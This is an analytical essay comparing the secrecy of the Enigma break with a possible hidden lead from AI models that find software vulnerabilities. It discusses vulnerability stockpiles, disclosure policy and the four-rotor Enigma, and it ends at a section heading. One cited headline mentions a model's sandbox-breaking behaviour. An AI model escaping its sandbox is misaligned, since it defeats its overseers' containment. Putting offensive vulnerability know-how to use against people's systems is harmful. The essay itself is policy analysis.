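# Where codebreaking precedents fail as analogies for a hidden AI lead in cyber operations

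## What is being compared, and why do the old codebreaking secrets seem relevant?

During the Second World War, British codebreakers read much of the radio traffic that German forces enciphered on the Enigma machine, and the German command never found out. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software within a few weeks. The two cases seem comparable because a state or company whose AI finds such flaws first could perhaps use them against its rivals' computers for years without the rivals noticing, much as Britain secretly read German messages.

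With its premises written out, the inference runs like this:

1. Some cipher breaks stayed secret for years while the people who held them were using them.
2. AI now gives the first holder of a strong flaw-finding model an advantage over rivals' computers, and the rivals cannot see it.
3. Therefore that advantage could stay secret for as long as the cipher breaks did.

Some cipher breaks are known to have stayed secret for years. Enigma is the best-known case, and a later one is Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. The claim about AI concerns a technology less than a year old, and how far it holds depends on what "advantage" means. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if whatever kept the cipher breaks secret also applies to software.

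### Ciphers, keys and breaks

A cipher is a procedure for turning readable text into unreadable text and back again, and a key is the changeable setting that the procedure uses. In the simplest textbook cipher, the procedure is to move every letter some number of places along the alphabet, and the key is that number. With a key of 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. An enemy who steals a key can read only the messages that use it. A cipher break is a method that lets an outsider read messages enciphered with a given system even after the key changes, such as a way to work out the number from the messages themselves.

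Enigma was a far better cipher. Pressing a letter sent current through a set of rotors, wheels with scrambled internal wiring, and lit up a different letter. The rotors moved with each keystroke, so the same letter came out differently the next time. A plugboard at the front swapped further pairs of letters. Operators changed the settings every day. For the version with three rotors chosen from five and ten plugboard cables, there were 60 ways to choose and order the rotors, 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions, and about 150.7 trillion ways to connect the plugboard:

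60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.59 × 10²⁰

ZME Science puts the number of Enigma configurations at "over 150 quintillion." Nobody could try them all, so German confidence in the machine was reasonable by that measure.

The codebreakers narrowed down the possible settings by guessing that a message contained a stock phrase or place name, which they called a crib. Because of its wiring, Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so they could slide the crib along the intercepted text and discard every position where a letter of the crib lined up with the same letter in the text. A machine called the bombe, which Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved, then ran through the rotor positions and eliminated those that contradicted the guess, leaving a short list of candidates for the day's key. Once the codebreakers had the right one, they could read everything sent on that key until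 it changed.

Knowing how to break a cipher is still different from having the key to a particular message. The general method for breaking Enigma had been public for decades when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved a wartime message that had resisted every earlier attempt. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes an account of the solution in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*. A user asked the model only to see whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on a history website. Astra chose one, guessed that it contained the place name ROSENOW twice in a row, wrote its own Enigma simulator and bombe in software, and recovered the key.

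### Enigma and Ultra

The break began in Poland, where the mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the German army's rotors at the end of 1932. The Polish cipher bureau then read Enigma traffic for several years, until German changes to the machine and its procedures demanded more resources than the bureau had. In July 1939 the Poles shared what they knew with Britain and France. The British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, solved their first wartime keys in January 1940. They read traffic in the German air force's main key almost daily from May 1940 and naval traffic regularly from the middle of 1941. "Ultra" was the British name for the intelligence from this work and from breaks in other high-grade ciphers, including the one that protected the German high command's teleprinters.

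Britain read only some of the Enigma traffic. Each German network had its own keys, and Bletchley solved some of them daily, some late and some never. When the Atlantic submarines switched to a four-rotor machine in February 1942, Bletchley could not read their messages until December. The Germans had tightened the system as a precaution, without knowing that anyone was reading their traffic.

Britain used the Enigma break against Germany for a little over five years, from January 1940 to May 1945. Counting from the Polish work, the break was in use for about twelve years. The public learned of it only in the 1970s, mainly through F. W. Winterbotham's book *The Ultra Secret* (1974). During the three decades after the war, the secret was kept from historians and later users of similar machines, but the enemy it had been used against no longer existed. A hidden AI lead would have to last while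 the rival was still maintaining its computers and looking for intruders, so the five years of wartime use are a fairer comparison than the full period of secrecy.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits, zero-days and patches

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owner forbids. An exploit is a working technique or program that uses the error. Some exploits only crash the target, while others let the attacker read its files or take it over.

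Mythos Preview found a small error of this kind in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that many firewalls run on. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. Anyone able to connect to the machine could send a start value so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. The system then tried to write to a memory location that did not exist, and crashed. Niels Provos had written the code as a doctoral student 27 years earlier. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a story that Hindustan Times ran as *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, that most hackers would not have looked there because they would have assumed that others had already examined the code closely.

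A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects only the systems on which someone installs it. An N-day is a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere.

Hackers more often break in through known flaws, stolen passwords or trickery than through zero-days, according to the same newspaper story. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that nation-states, however, have long had the means to find or buy zero-days for use against valuable, well-defended targets. Those are the targets that matter for the comparison with Ultra.

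AI could also break ciphers, as the old codebreakers did. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes two attacks that Mythos Preview developed, at a computing cost of roughly $100,000 each. Its findings included weaknesses in a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic says the findings have no immediate effect on systems in use. A secret break of the full cipher would resemble Ultra much more closely than any collection of software flaws, but nobody has reported one, and the argument about an AI lead depends on software flaws.

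### What the models can do in late 2026

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own technical account, that the company did not train it specifically for this work and that the skill came with general progress in coding and reasoning. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and ask the model, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms guesses and runs the program to test them. Many copies work at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model has ranked as most promising. A final copy checks that each reported bug is real and worth attention. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old one.

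The larger jump was in writing exploits. Given flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's outer layers of defence, so these exploits alone would not have been enough to break into a real user's machine. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and found a finished exploit in the morning.

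Anthropic withheld the model from public release. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to large firms and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their products before others had a similar tool. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities had been found in roughly the first month. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

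Much of this relies on Anthropic's own claims, and outsiders have tested only parts of it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. IAPS reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. These results are independent evidence of a real advance in carrying out attacks, but not in finding unknown flaws.

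The sceptics have a better case on finding vulnerabilities. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had not disclosed how often Mythos raised false alarms, and noted that the security firm Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. In June, Schneier flatly denied in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Aisle's result does not settle that question, because recognising a published flaw is easier than searching a whole program for it. Anthropic reported in May that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the more serious open-source findings and confirmed 90.6% as real. Individual maintainers can see a higher share of false alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's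 Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the reports Anthropic had sent him and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. It also reports an analyst's finding that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger were duplicates.

Later models have gone further. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. That figure is weak evidence of skill at finding new bugs, since models can remember known flaws rather than discover them, as Carlini and colleagues had warned. Two other reports are more informative. A Mozilla engineer said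 the model roughly doubled the discovery figures of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. An unnamed security firm, cited by Anthropic, said every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

Access has widened too. The public version of the same model, Fable 5.2, has filters that block exploit writing and penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points). Organisations can apply for access to Mythos itself, and Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it to scan code. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, says that such tools have put these powers in everyone's hands, which overstates access to exploit writing but is closer to the truth for finding flaws.

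None of this has been a hidden lead, meaning an advantage whose existence or extent the rival does not know. Anthropic announced its model, and on the same day Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was finishing a similar one. The US National Security Agency apparently began using Mythos for offensive hacking, and the press had the story by June, including Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. The argument about a hidden lead concerns a hypothetical case in which somebody reaches this point first and keeps quiet.

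### Three things that could be hidden

Such a holder might be hiding any of three things, and they are worth keeping apart because different events would end them.

Whoever holds the lead might hide a stock, meaning the undisclosed vulnerabilities it holds at a given time. Anthropic had one in April 2026, when over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. The company disclosed that the stock existed but kept its contents secret. It also published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the reports, which will let it prove later that it had them without revealing now what they say. A stock shrinks as software makers fix the flaws in it, whether or not they know that anyone was holding them.

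It might instead hide the capability to find new vulnerabilities, which consists of the model, computing power and staff. IAPS makes this distinction, writing that states with enough computing power could look for flaws on demand in a target's specific software, "rather than stockpiling a static inventory". Patching a flaw leaves the capability that found it intact. This kind of lead would end if a rival built an equally good capability or learned that it should build one.

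It might also hide access already gained to a rival's systems. An intruder who is inside a network can create accounts, copy passwords and leave other ways back in, and then no longer needs the original flaw. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, said on ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that a state with such a model would want to set up a quiet, persistent presence for espionage. More flaws may help less with this than one would expect. Healey argues that long-running espionage depends mainly on deception to stay unnoticed once inside, and that the most capable intruders have often had plenty of flaws to use anyway.

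At Bletchley Park, the stock was the keys solved on a given day, and the capability was the bombes, methods and people that would solve the next day's. Bletchley did not need the third element, access to German machines, because its operators listened to radio signals from a distance.

### Who makes the comparison, and the best case for it

PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, makes the comparison explicitly but draws the opposite conclusion. Announcing a working exploit, it argues, is like Churchill saying on the radio that Enigma has been broken. The announcement gives no details, but it tells everyone that there is something to find and roughly where. Bletchley's secret held for decades, whereas today "exploits do not survive a teaser tweet". This argument applies to holders who announce what they have, and it leaves open how long a secret could last if its holder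 stayed silent.

Other writers come close to this comparison but don't make it. Buchanan says that a government focused on offence would keep such a capability quiet so that nobody looked for the flaws. The historical parallels on that programme came from its host, Jordan Schneider, who proposed the atomic bomb, which only the United States had for four years, and the "happy times" of 1942, when German submarines sank poorly protected ships with little opposition. Everyone could see both of these advantages. Defense.info's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* does discuss the codebreakers, but as a lesson about people and machines working together. None of these writers claims that an AI lead could stay hidden as long as Ultra did, so the three-step argument is best read as a reconstruction of a tempting line of thought, not anyone's stated position.

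A hidden AI lead might reasonably seem able to outlast Britain's reading of Enigma messages, which went on for about five years. The OpenBSD flaw sat in public source code for 27 years, and another, in the video software FFmpeg, went unnoticed for 16, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. If developers, testers and friendly researchers can all miss errors for that long, a party that alone knew about them might seem to have decades to use them. The secret might also seem easier to keep, since a small team at Anthropic did the searching in April 2026, whereas Bletchley Park and its outstations employed some 9,000 people by the end of the war and commanders in every theatre received Ultra. And Bletchley depended on one family of machines, which a sufficiently worried German command could have withdrawn, while a model that works on every major operating system and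 browser does not depend on any one of them.

The age of the flaws doesn't show that a hidden lead would last. One bug went unnoticed for 27 years, but in that time nobody was looking for it with a tool like Mythos and, as far as anyone knows, nobody was using it. Its age is evidence of how quickly flaws were found in the past. A hidden lead would have to survive while its holder uses the flaws and others may soon be able to find them.

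### What let Ultra last

Ultra lasted because several things were true at once, and Britain controlled only some of them.

The target, Germany, kept the basic Enigma design in service until its surrender. It had distributed tens of thousands of machines to ships, headquarters and airfields, and replacing them mid-war would have been an enormous undertaking. Germany did alter the machine and its procedures several times, for example by adding a fourth rotor to the submarines' machines. Each change delayed Bletchley's codebreakers, but they could usually adapt their method.

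Passive interception also gave the target nothing to see. It collects signals in transit without touching the sender's or receiver's equipment, so it leaves no trace on either. A German signals officer who took his Enigma apart would have found nothing wrong with it. An exploit, by contrast, has to run on the victim's computer, where it may leave evidence for an investigator to find.

Nobody told the Germans that Enigma had been broken. The Poles and the French knew it was breakable, and the Germans held several of the people who knew during the war, but none of them revealed it. The Soviet Union learned of the British work from a spy and had no motive to warn Germany. Enigma had no equivalent of the outside researchers who routinely look for flaws in other people's software and report them to the maker. These researchers can expose a flaw that someone else was keeping secret, without knowing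 that anyone had already found it.

Finally, the use of the intelligence did not alert the target. This was the condition Britain had to work for, because a submarine command that keeps losing supply ships at remote meeting points will ask how the enemy knew where to look. German officers asked this more than once and settled on other explanations, some of which the British had deliberately supplied.

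## What changes when the lead rests on many separate flaws instead of one cipher?

If German officers had realized that Britain was reading Enigma and replaced it, Britain would have lost most of Ultra at once, because the bombes, the cribs and much of the staff's training served a single cipher design. A software flaw, by contrast, lets an attacker into a particular program, sometimes only in certain versions. When a browser maker fixes one flaw, the attacker can still use others in mail servers and firewalls.

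But an attacker often needs several flaws for one operation. Taking over a phone through a web page can require one flaw to run code inside the browser, another to escape the compartment that confines that code, and a third to gain control of the operating system. This sequence is called a chain, and patching any one of the flaws stops the attack until the attacker finds a substitute. Commercial spyware makers plan for this. According to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*, the Israeli firm NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-day exploits and moved from one to the next as companies issued patches. Bletchley's only such spares were the teleprinter cipher and a few lesser systems.

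In practice the contrast is less sharp. Because the networks had separate keys, Bletchley could lose one, as it lost the Atlantic submarines in 1942, and go on reading others. It never solved the Gestapo's key. But the networks used the same type of machine. In January 1944 the German air force began using a reflector, the part that sends the current back through the rotors, that operators could rewire. The bombes relied on knowing that wiring, so general use of the new part would have threatened Bletchley's access to every network at once, but the air force introduced it only in places.

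Software also has shared parts, such as the Linux operating system, a few browsers and libraries like OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic. Much of the world's computing relies on them, so one flaw in any of them can give attackers access to machines in every country. Healey recalls SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program that used a flaw in Microsoft's database software in January 2003. Within ten minutes of its release, it had scanned over 90% of the internet and infected essentially every vulnerable machine. A single flaw can therefore reach further than the Enigma break did, although attackers have to use it on each target.

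### An illustrative stock of 100 flaws

Suppose a party holds 100 undisclosed flaws, and each has a 5.7% chance of being lost in any year, independently of the others. The 5.7% rate is an estimate of how often outsiders find the same flaw, which *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) takes from a RAND Corporation study. The number of flaws and the independence of their losses are assumptions for illustration.

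- Average loss in a year: 100 × 0.057 = 5.7 flaws
- Chance that all 100 survive the year: 0.943¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%
- Chance that a given chain of three survives the year: 0.943³ ≈ 0.84

In a given year, the holder would almost certainly lose some of its flaws but keep most of them. In about four years out of five it would lose between three and eight, and the chance of losing half or more in one year is below one in 10³⁴. The holder of a cipher break, by contrast, tends to lose nothing for long periods and then may lose everything.

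After five years, roughly as long as Britain read Enigma traffic during the war, about 75 of the 100 flaws would remain even if the holder never found another. A chain that needed three particular flaws would have a 41% chance of still working. If the holder had three interchangeable flaws for each link, the chance that at least one complete chain still worked would rise to about 95%, so having spares matters more than how long any one flaw lasts. On these assumptions, a collection of flaws would give more durable access to at least some important systems than a cipher break would, but less reliable access to one particular system by one particular route.

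### Losing many flaws together

The assumption that flaws are lost independently is the most likely to be wrong. In the table, every flaw has the same 5.7% yearly risk, and only the grouping of losses changes.

| How flaws are lost | Average yearly loss | No flaw lost | 20 or more lost | All 100 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each separately | 5.7 | 0.3% | about 1 in a million | practically zero |
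| In five groups of 20, each lost whole | 5.7 | 75% | 25% | about 1 in 1.7 million |
| All together | 5.7 | 94% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The bottom row represents the cipher break, which is a single point of failure. A real stock of flaws probably belongs somewhere above that row, because several kinds of event can remove many flaws at once.

A new protection can make a whole class of exploits fail. Many exploits work by making a program read or write memory it should not touch, and a processor that checks each access can block them without anyone finding the individual errors. The errors remain, though, and an attacker may find a way round the check. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, from an interview programme, notes that the security firm Calif overcame the memory protection in Apple's M5 chip with the help of Mythos. The holder of a lead might therefore lose many working exploits to a new protection,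 but only until it adapts them.

A software maker can also overhaul its code. Healey recounts that after Code Red and Nimda, two worms that exploited Microsoft's software before SQL Slammer did, some 8,500 Microsoft employees stopped developing new Windows features for two months while security engineers retrained staff to write safer software. Anyone holding a collection of Windows flaws at the time risked losing many of them, even if the people fixing the code did not know the collection existed.

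The newest threat to many flaws at once is a scan of an entire program with a strong model. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* reports from internal Microsoft records that in April 2026 Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software. A spy agency with a dozen SharePoint flaws could lose several of them when Microsoft patches those bugs. Theft is another threat, because a thief who copies a whole collection puts every flaw in it at risk, whatever software the flaws are in. Clary points to the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks incidents, in which outsiders obtained and published American hacking tools.

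Nobody has measured how often such events strike a secret stock of flaws, so the middle row of the table only illustrates the effect of grouping and isn't a forecast. A stock spread across unrelated products would survive most of these events, while one concentrated in a single browser would be much more like a broken cipher.

### Are flaws sparse or dense in mature code?

The number of flaws left to find also affects how much of the holder's stock a scan or a round of patches removes. If a well-tested program has only a few left, others who look hard will probably find the same ones as the holder, and each fix matters. If it has thousands, others will mostly find different ones. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) traces the dispute over whether flaws are sparse or dense to the security researcher Dan Geer, who argued that if they are dense, fixing one more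 is "essentially irrelevant to security". A hidden lead that rests on a stock of flaws would therefore be more durable if flaws are dense than if they are sparse.

Older evidence on whether patching depletes the supply of flaws is mixed. Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD through 15 releases over seven and a half years and found that reports of flaws in its original code became significantly less frequent, which is consistent with a shrinking supply. Still, half of those flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years. Rescorla found that discoveries in two widely used web servers continued at a roughly constant rate, which is consistent with a supply too large for patching to reduce noticeably. New code also brings new flaws, even where old code improves.

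Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos claim to settle the sparse-or-dense dispute with a proof. They wrote a 622-line program that starts with 11 flaws and produces a module with five more each time it runs. After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* flaws, and *k* has no upper limit. This proves that a program *can* have endless flaws, but the dispute is about programs like OpenBSD and Firefox, whose developers are trying to remove flaws. The proof is very little help in estimating how many remain in those programs.

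One can try to estimate the number from successive searches. Suppose that two searches of equal effort each catch the same fraction of the flaws present, and that the first catch is fixed before the second search begins. If the catches are n₁ and n₂, the number at the start was

N₀ = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

Aggarwal and Singh give two invented examples in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, published by the bug-bounty company HackerOne. If one team finds 80 flaws and the next finds 60, the estimated starting total is 320. If an AI system finds 800 and then 720, the estimate is 8,000. Aggarwal and Singh conclude that flaws in real software are probably dense and that older tools found only a small share of them.

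The Firefox results can't be used for this calculation. Opus 4.6 scanned roughly 6,000 files in two weeks and filed 112 reports, of which Mozilla confirmed 22 as vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then found 271. The formula turns these counts into a starting population of about minus two, because the second searcher was far stronger than the first. The counts may not be comparable either. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* says that only three of the 271 warranted their own entries in the public CVE catalogue, whereas all 22 earlier ones had them. This makes the jump from 22 to 271 hard to interpret, though the other 268 aren't necessarily trivial, since Mozilla often groups bugs found internally under one entry.

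Mozilla sees the same result as good news. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. If so, the model was finding the kinds of flaws people could already find, only much faster. The supply of such flaws may be limited, but we can't tell from 271 fixes in one release how close defenders are to finding them all.

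People disagree about OpenBSD in the same way. Some think a bug that survived 27 years of scrutiny means there must be many more. MTS argues the opposite. If the program were dense with such bugs, the search should have found something like a thousand, and finding one old bug there and several hundred in Firefox is what one would expect if each further flaw were harder to find. This argument undercounts the OpenBSD results, since the same search produced several dozen other findings, though Anthropic did not describe them all as serious. Several dozen is well short of a thousand, but too many to support the idea that almost nothing was left.

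Other results from 2026 vary with the program. In an opinion article, Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a member of the security firm Xint says that its team reproduced Mythos's finds in FreeBSD and FFmpeg and discovered 12 more zero-days in the same code. This is a vendor's claim, but it is consistent with dense flaws. At Microsoft, Mythos found more SharePoint bugs in the first half of May than in all of April, so there was no visible sign that the supply was running out. But the newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Daniel Stenberg ran Mythos on cURL's 178,000 lines and thought the results no more advanced than those of existing tools. A small program that its maintainer has checked for years may have fewer flaws left to find.

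Large programs probably held far more flaws than earlier tools could reach, and probably nobody yet knows how quickly that number falls once a strong model has searched them. A useful test would be to run a model on a program, have the maker fix the flaws it finds, and then run the same model again with the same effort. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as its predecessor, which is some evidence that many flaws remain after a search, but this again compares a stronger searcher with a weaker one.

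The older estimates of how long flaws stay secret have the same ambiguity. In a 2017 conference presentation, Herr, Ablon and colleagues observed that long lives and few independent discoveries could mean either that flaws are dense or that they are hard to find. Rivals with good models will shorten those lives if flaws lasted because few people had the skill to find them, but will shorten them less if flaws lasted because there were so many that searchers seldom found the same one.

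A large supply of flaws may include few that are useful to an attacker. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports a Google study in which monthly additions to the CVE catalogue roughly doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740. Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. More might have worked, since attackers had no need to try most of the others, but the figure does suggest that counting flaws overstates the value of a stock. AI-found flaws may be worth more than average. Half of those Google identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest, although Google thinks this mostly reflects where researchers point their tools.

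### Shared exposure

Britain could keep the Enigma break secret without leaving its own messages exposed, because its forces did not use Enigma. Their main cipher machine, Typex, was based on a commercial version of Enigma, but Britain had improved the design and could change its machines without revealing anything to Germany.

A country that knows of a flaw in Linux or a common browser usually runs that software too, in its ministries, banks, hospitals and power companies. If it keeps the flaw secret, those institutions remain open to attack by anyone else who finds it. It could write a private fix for the systems it controls, at least where the source code is public. But protecting the whole country would mean distributing the fix widely, and a rival could then get a copy and work out which flaw it repairs.

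In the 100-flaw example, losing about six flaws a year hardly affects what the holder can attack, but the chance that somebody else finds at least one of the 100 is 99.7%. The finder may be a researcher who reports it or an enemy who keeps it, and an enemy may need only one. A larger stock gives the holder more ways into a rival's systems, but it also makes it more likely that the rival knows one of the same flaws.

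The pressure to disclose flaws in common software had no equivalent at Bletchley, and it makes a lead built on such flaws more fragile than a cipher break. The pressure is weaker when the flaw is in something only the rival uses, such as a domestically made office program or a specialised military system. A state that wanted to keep flaws secret for a long time would have reason to prefer those targets, because its position would then be much closer to Britain's.

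### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and "nobody but us"

The United States has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the competing interests of different parts of government. An agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it, and representatives of intelligence, defence and civilian agencies weigh its value for spying or attack against the harm others could do with it. They consider how widely the affected product is used and how likely others are to find the flaw. Then they either tell the maker or keep the flaw secret and review the decision later.

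Clary writes that the government first acknowledged the process in 2014, after allegations that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, and kept quiet. The presentation by Herr and colleagues puts the share of flaws disclosed at more than 91%. This percentage counts a minor bug and a flaw in every iPhone equally, so we can learn little from it about what the government kept. Clary argued that disclosing few flaws would not in itself prove bad faith, because if rivals seldom find the same flaws, an honest weighing will often favour keeping them secret.

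An older idea in this debate, "nobody but us" or NOBUS, describes a weakness that only the United States can use. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, explained it in 2013 with the example of weakened encryption that still takes vast computing power to break. If no rival has that much computing power, leaving the weakness in place exposes no one in the United States.

A flaw that only one AI model can find is a weaker case of NOBUS than Hayden's encryption example, in which a rival that learned of the weakness still could not use it. With an ordinary software flaw, the only barrier is finding it, and a competent team that knows where it is can usually write an exploit. Buchanan came close to a NOBUS claim on ChinaTalk when he said that a state with Mythos would "almost by definition" find vulnerabilities that nobody else knew of. He also expected others to catch up, though he thought the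 computing power required and export controls would slow them down.

Microsoft's engineers were working to a much shorter schedule. ProPublica describes a meeting in which a manager told them to treat 31 May as the day the rest of the world would have caught up. One engineer asked whether a release on 1 June meant that "on June 2 the adversaries will have our bugs", and colleagues agreed. The date was a planning assumption at a company trying to hurry its staff, and it concerned the model's public release. But Google had already reported on 11 May that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day, so Anthropic's partners were clearly not the only ones who could find at least some unknown flaws.

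Much of the discussion of the VEP since April has been about the volume of flaws. Its committee weighs flaws one by one, a process that was not designed for a model that can find hundreds in a month. Buchanan called Project Glasswing one of the first attempts by a private company to run its own equities process. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official on the same programme, said that the success of the government's version depends on makers acting urgently on what it tells them. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that agencies may soon face more flaws than they can patch quickly and will have to fix only the worst. In September, *After the Flood*, by Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), argued that the expected surge in flaws requires changes to how the United States decides which ones to keep for offensive operations. Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator,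 has worked close to that process.

The new government machinery so far is for repairing flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that checks reports of AI-found flaws, removes duplicates, passes them to software makers and helps distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily. The Treasury, the civilian cyber agency CISA and the Department of War, which includes the NSA, run it jointly. The government is thus helping software makers fix flaws that its own hackers might want to use, and any flaw a partner reports to Gold Eagle could already be in the NSA's stock.

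## Are software flaws repaired sooner than broken ciphers were replaced?

A software maker can fix a flaw without knowing that a spy agency was using it, and the fix may change only a few lines of code. The German navy could stop Britain from reading its submarine messages only by changing the equipment or procedures of everyone on the network. That took months and required a senior officer who thought the change was worth the trouble. But a software fix works only where people install it, and in 2026 AI models were finding flaws faster than programmers could repair them.

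### The four-rotor Enigma of 1942

Germany had no proof that Enigma had been broken when it made the change that hurt Bletchley most. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, became suspicious in 1941. After a British submarine appeared at a remote refuelling point that September, he told the naval staff that the cause was either treason or a compromised cipher. The staff's inquiry, which reported on 24 October, found a more ordinary explanation for every incident it examined. But the British had also captured a submarine, U-570, and the staff could not rule out that its cipher machine had survived. According to a digest of Timothy Mulligan's research by the Naval Submarine League, this made the change, which the navy had already planned, seem more urgent.

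Dönitz could not have a completely new machine, because his submarines had to exchange messages with the rest of the navy. The new model instead had a thin fourth rotor next to the reflector, according to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history published by the NSA. The fourth rotor didn't turn while the operator typed, so it multiplied the possible settings by only 26. With this rotor in one of its 26 positions, the machine behaved exactly like the old one.

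The navy then had to get the machines to ships and stations around the world. Crypto Museum's *Enigma M4* dates the first deliveries to around May 1941 and says two manufacturers eventually built 9,649 machines. Until everyone on the network had one, operators ran the new machines in the old mode. A leaflet inside the lid told them to keep the letter A showing in the left-hand window and to re-encipher the whole message if they noticed it had slipped. On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic submarines began using the fourth rotor, with their own set of keys, called Triton. Even this modest change took about nine months from the first deliveries, not counting design time.

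Wilcox writes that the codebreakers already knew of the change from decrypted messages and captured papers, although Crypto Museum says it took Bletchley by surprise. In December 1941 a submarine mistakenly sent a message with the fourth rotor in use and then repeated it in the old mode, which let the codebreakers work out the new rotor's wiring. They still could not read the traffic after the change. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, blames the combination of the new machine, the separate keys and a new edition of the codebook that submarines used to shorten their weather reports. Bletchley could already read the same weather data when shore stations rebroadcast it in a weaker cipher. With the old codebook, it could reconstruct the exact text of a submarine's report and use it as a crib, until the navy replaced that codebook on 20 January 1942.

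British sailors seized the new edition from the sinking U-559 on 30 October. *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008) notes that it did not reach the codebreakers until 24 November. They then discovered that the submarines sent weather reports with the fourth rotor in its neutral position, because the shore weather stations could read only three-rotor messages. A bombe could test 60 rotor orders in this mode in about 17 hours. Testing them at every position of the fourth rotor would have taken 17 × 26 = 442 hours, or about 18 days. Bletchley began reading the traffic again on 13 December, 315 days after losing it.

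A cipher works only if the sender and receiver use the same system, so the navy had to prepare for months and then switch everyone on the same day. The oldest equipment on the network also limited how much the cipher could change. A software patch doesn't usually need this coordination. It can be ready within days, but owners install it at different times, and some never do.

Evidence of a break did not always lead to a repair either. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER* describes how the Germans found proof in 1939, including deciphered messages, that the Poles had been reading Enigma. They could not find out how, so they changed some procedures and dropped the matter. When Dönitz became suspicious again in early 1943, the navy had no replacement cipher ready, and the staff once more judged Enigma safe. The Allies did better with their own convoy cipher, which the Germans were reading. After heavy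 losses in March 1943, they worked out that it was compromised, and they revised it in June.

### How a software flaw gets repaired

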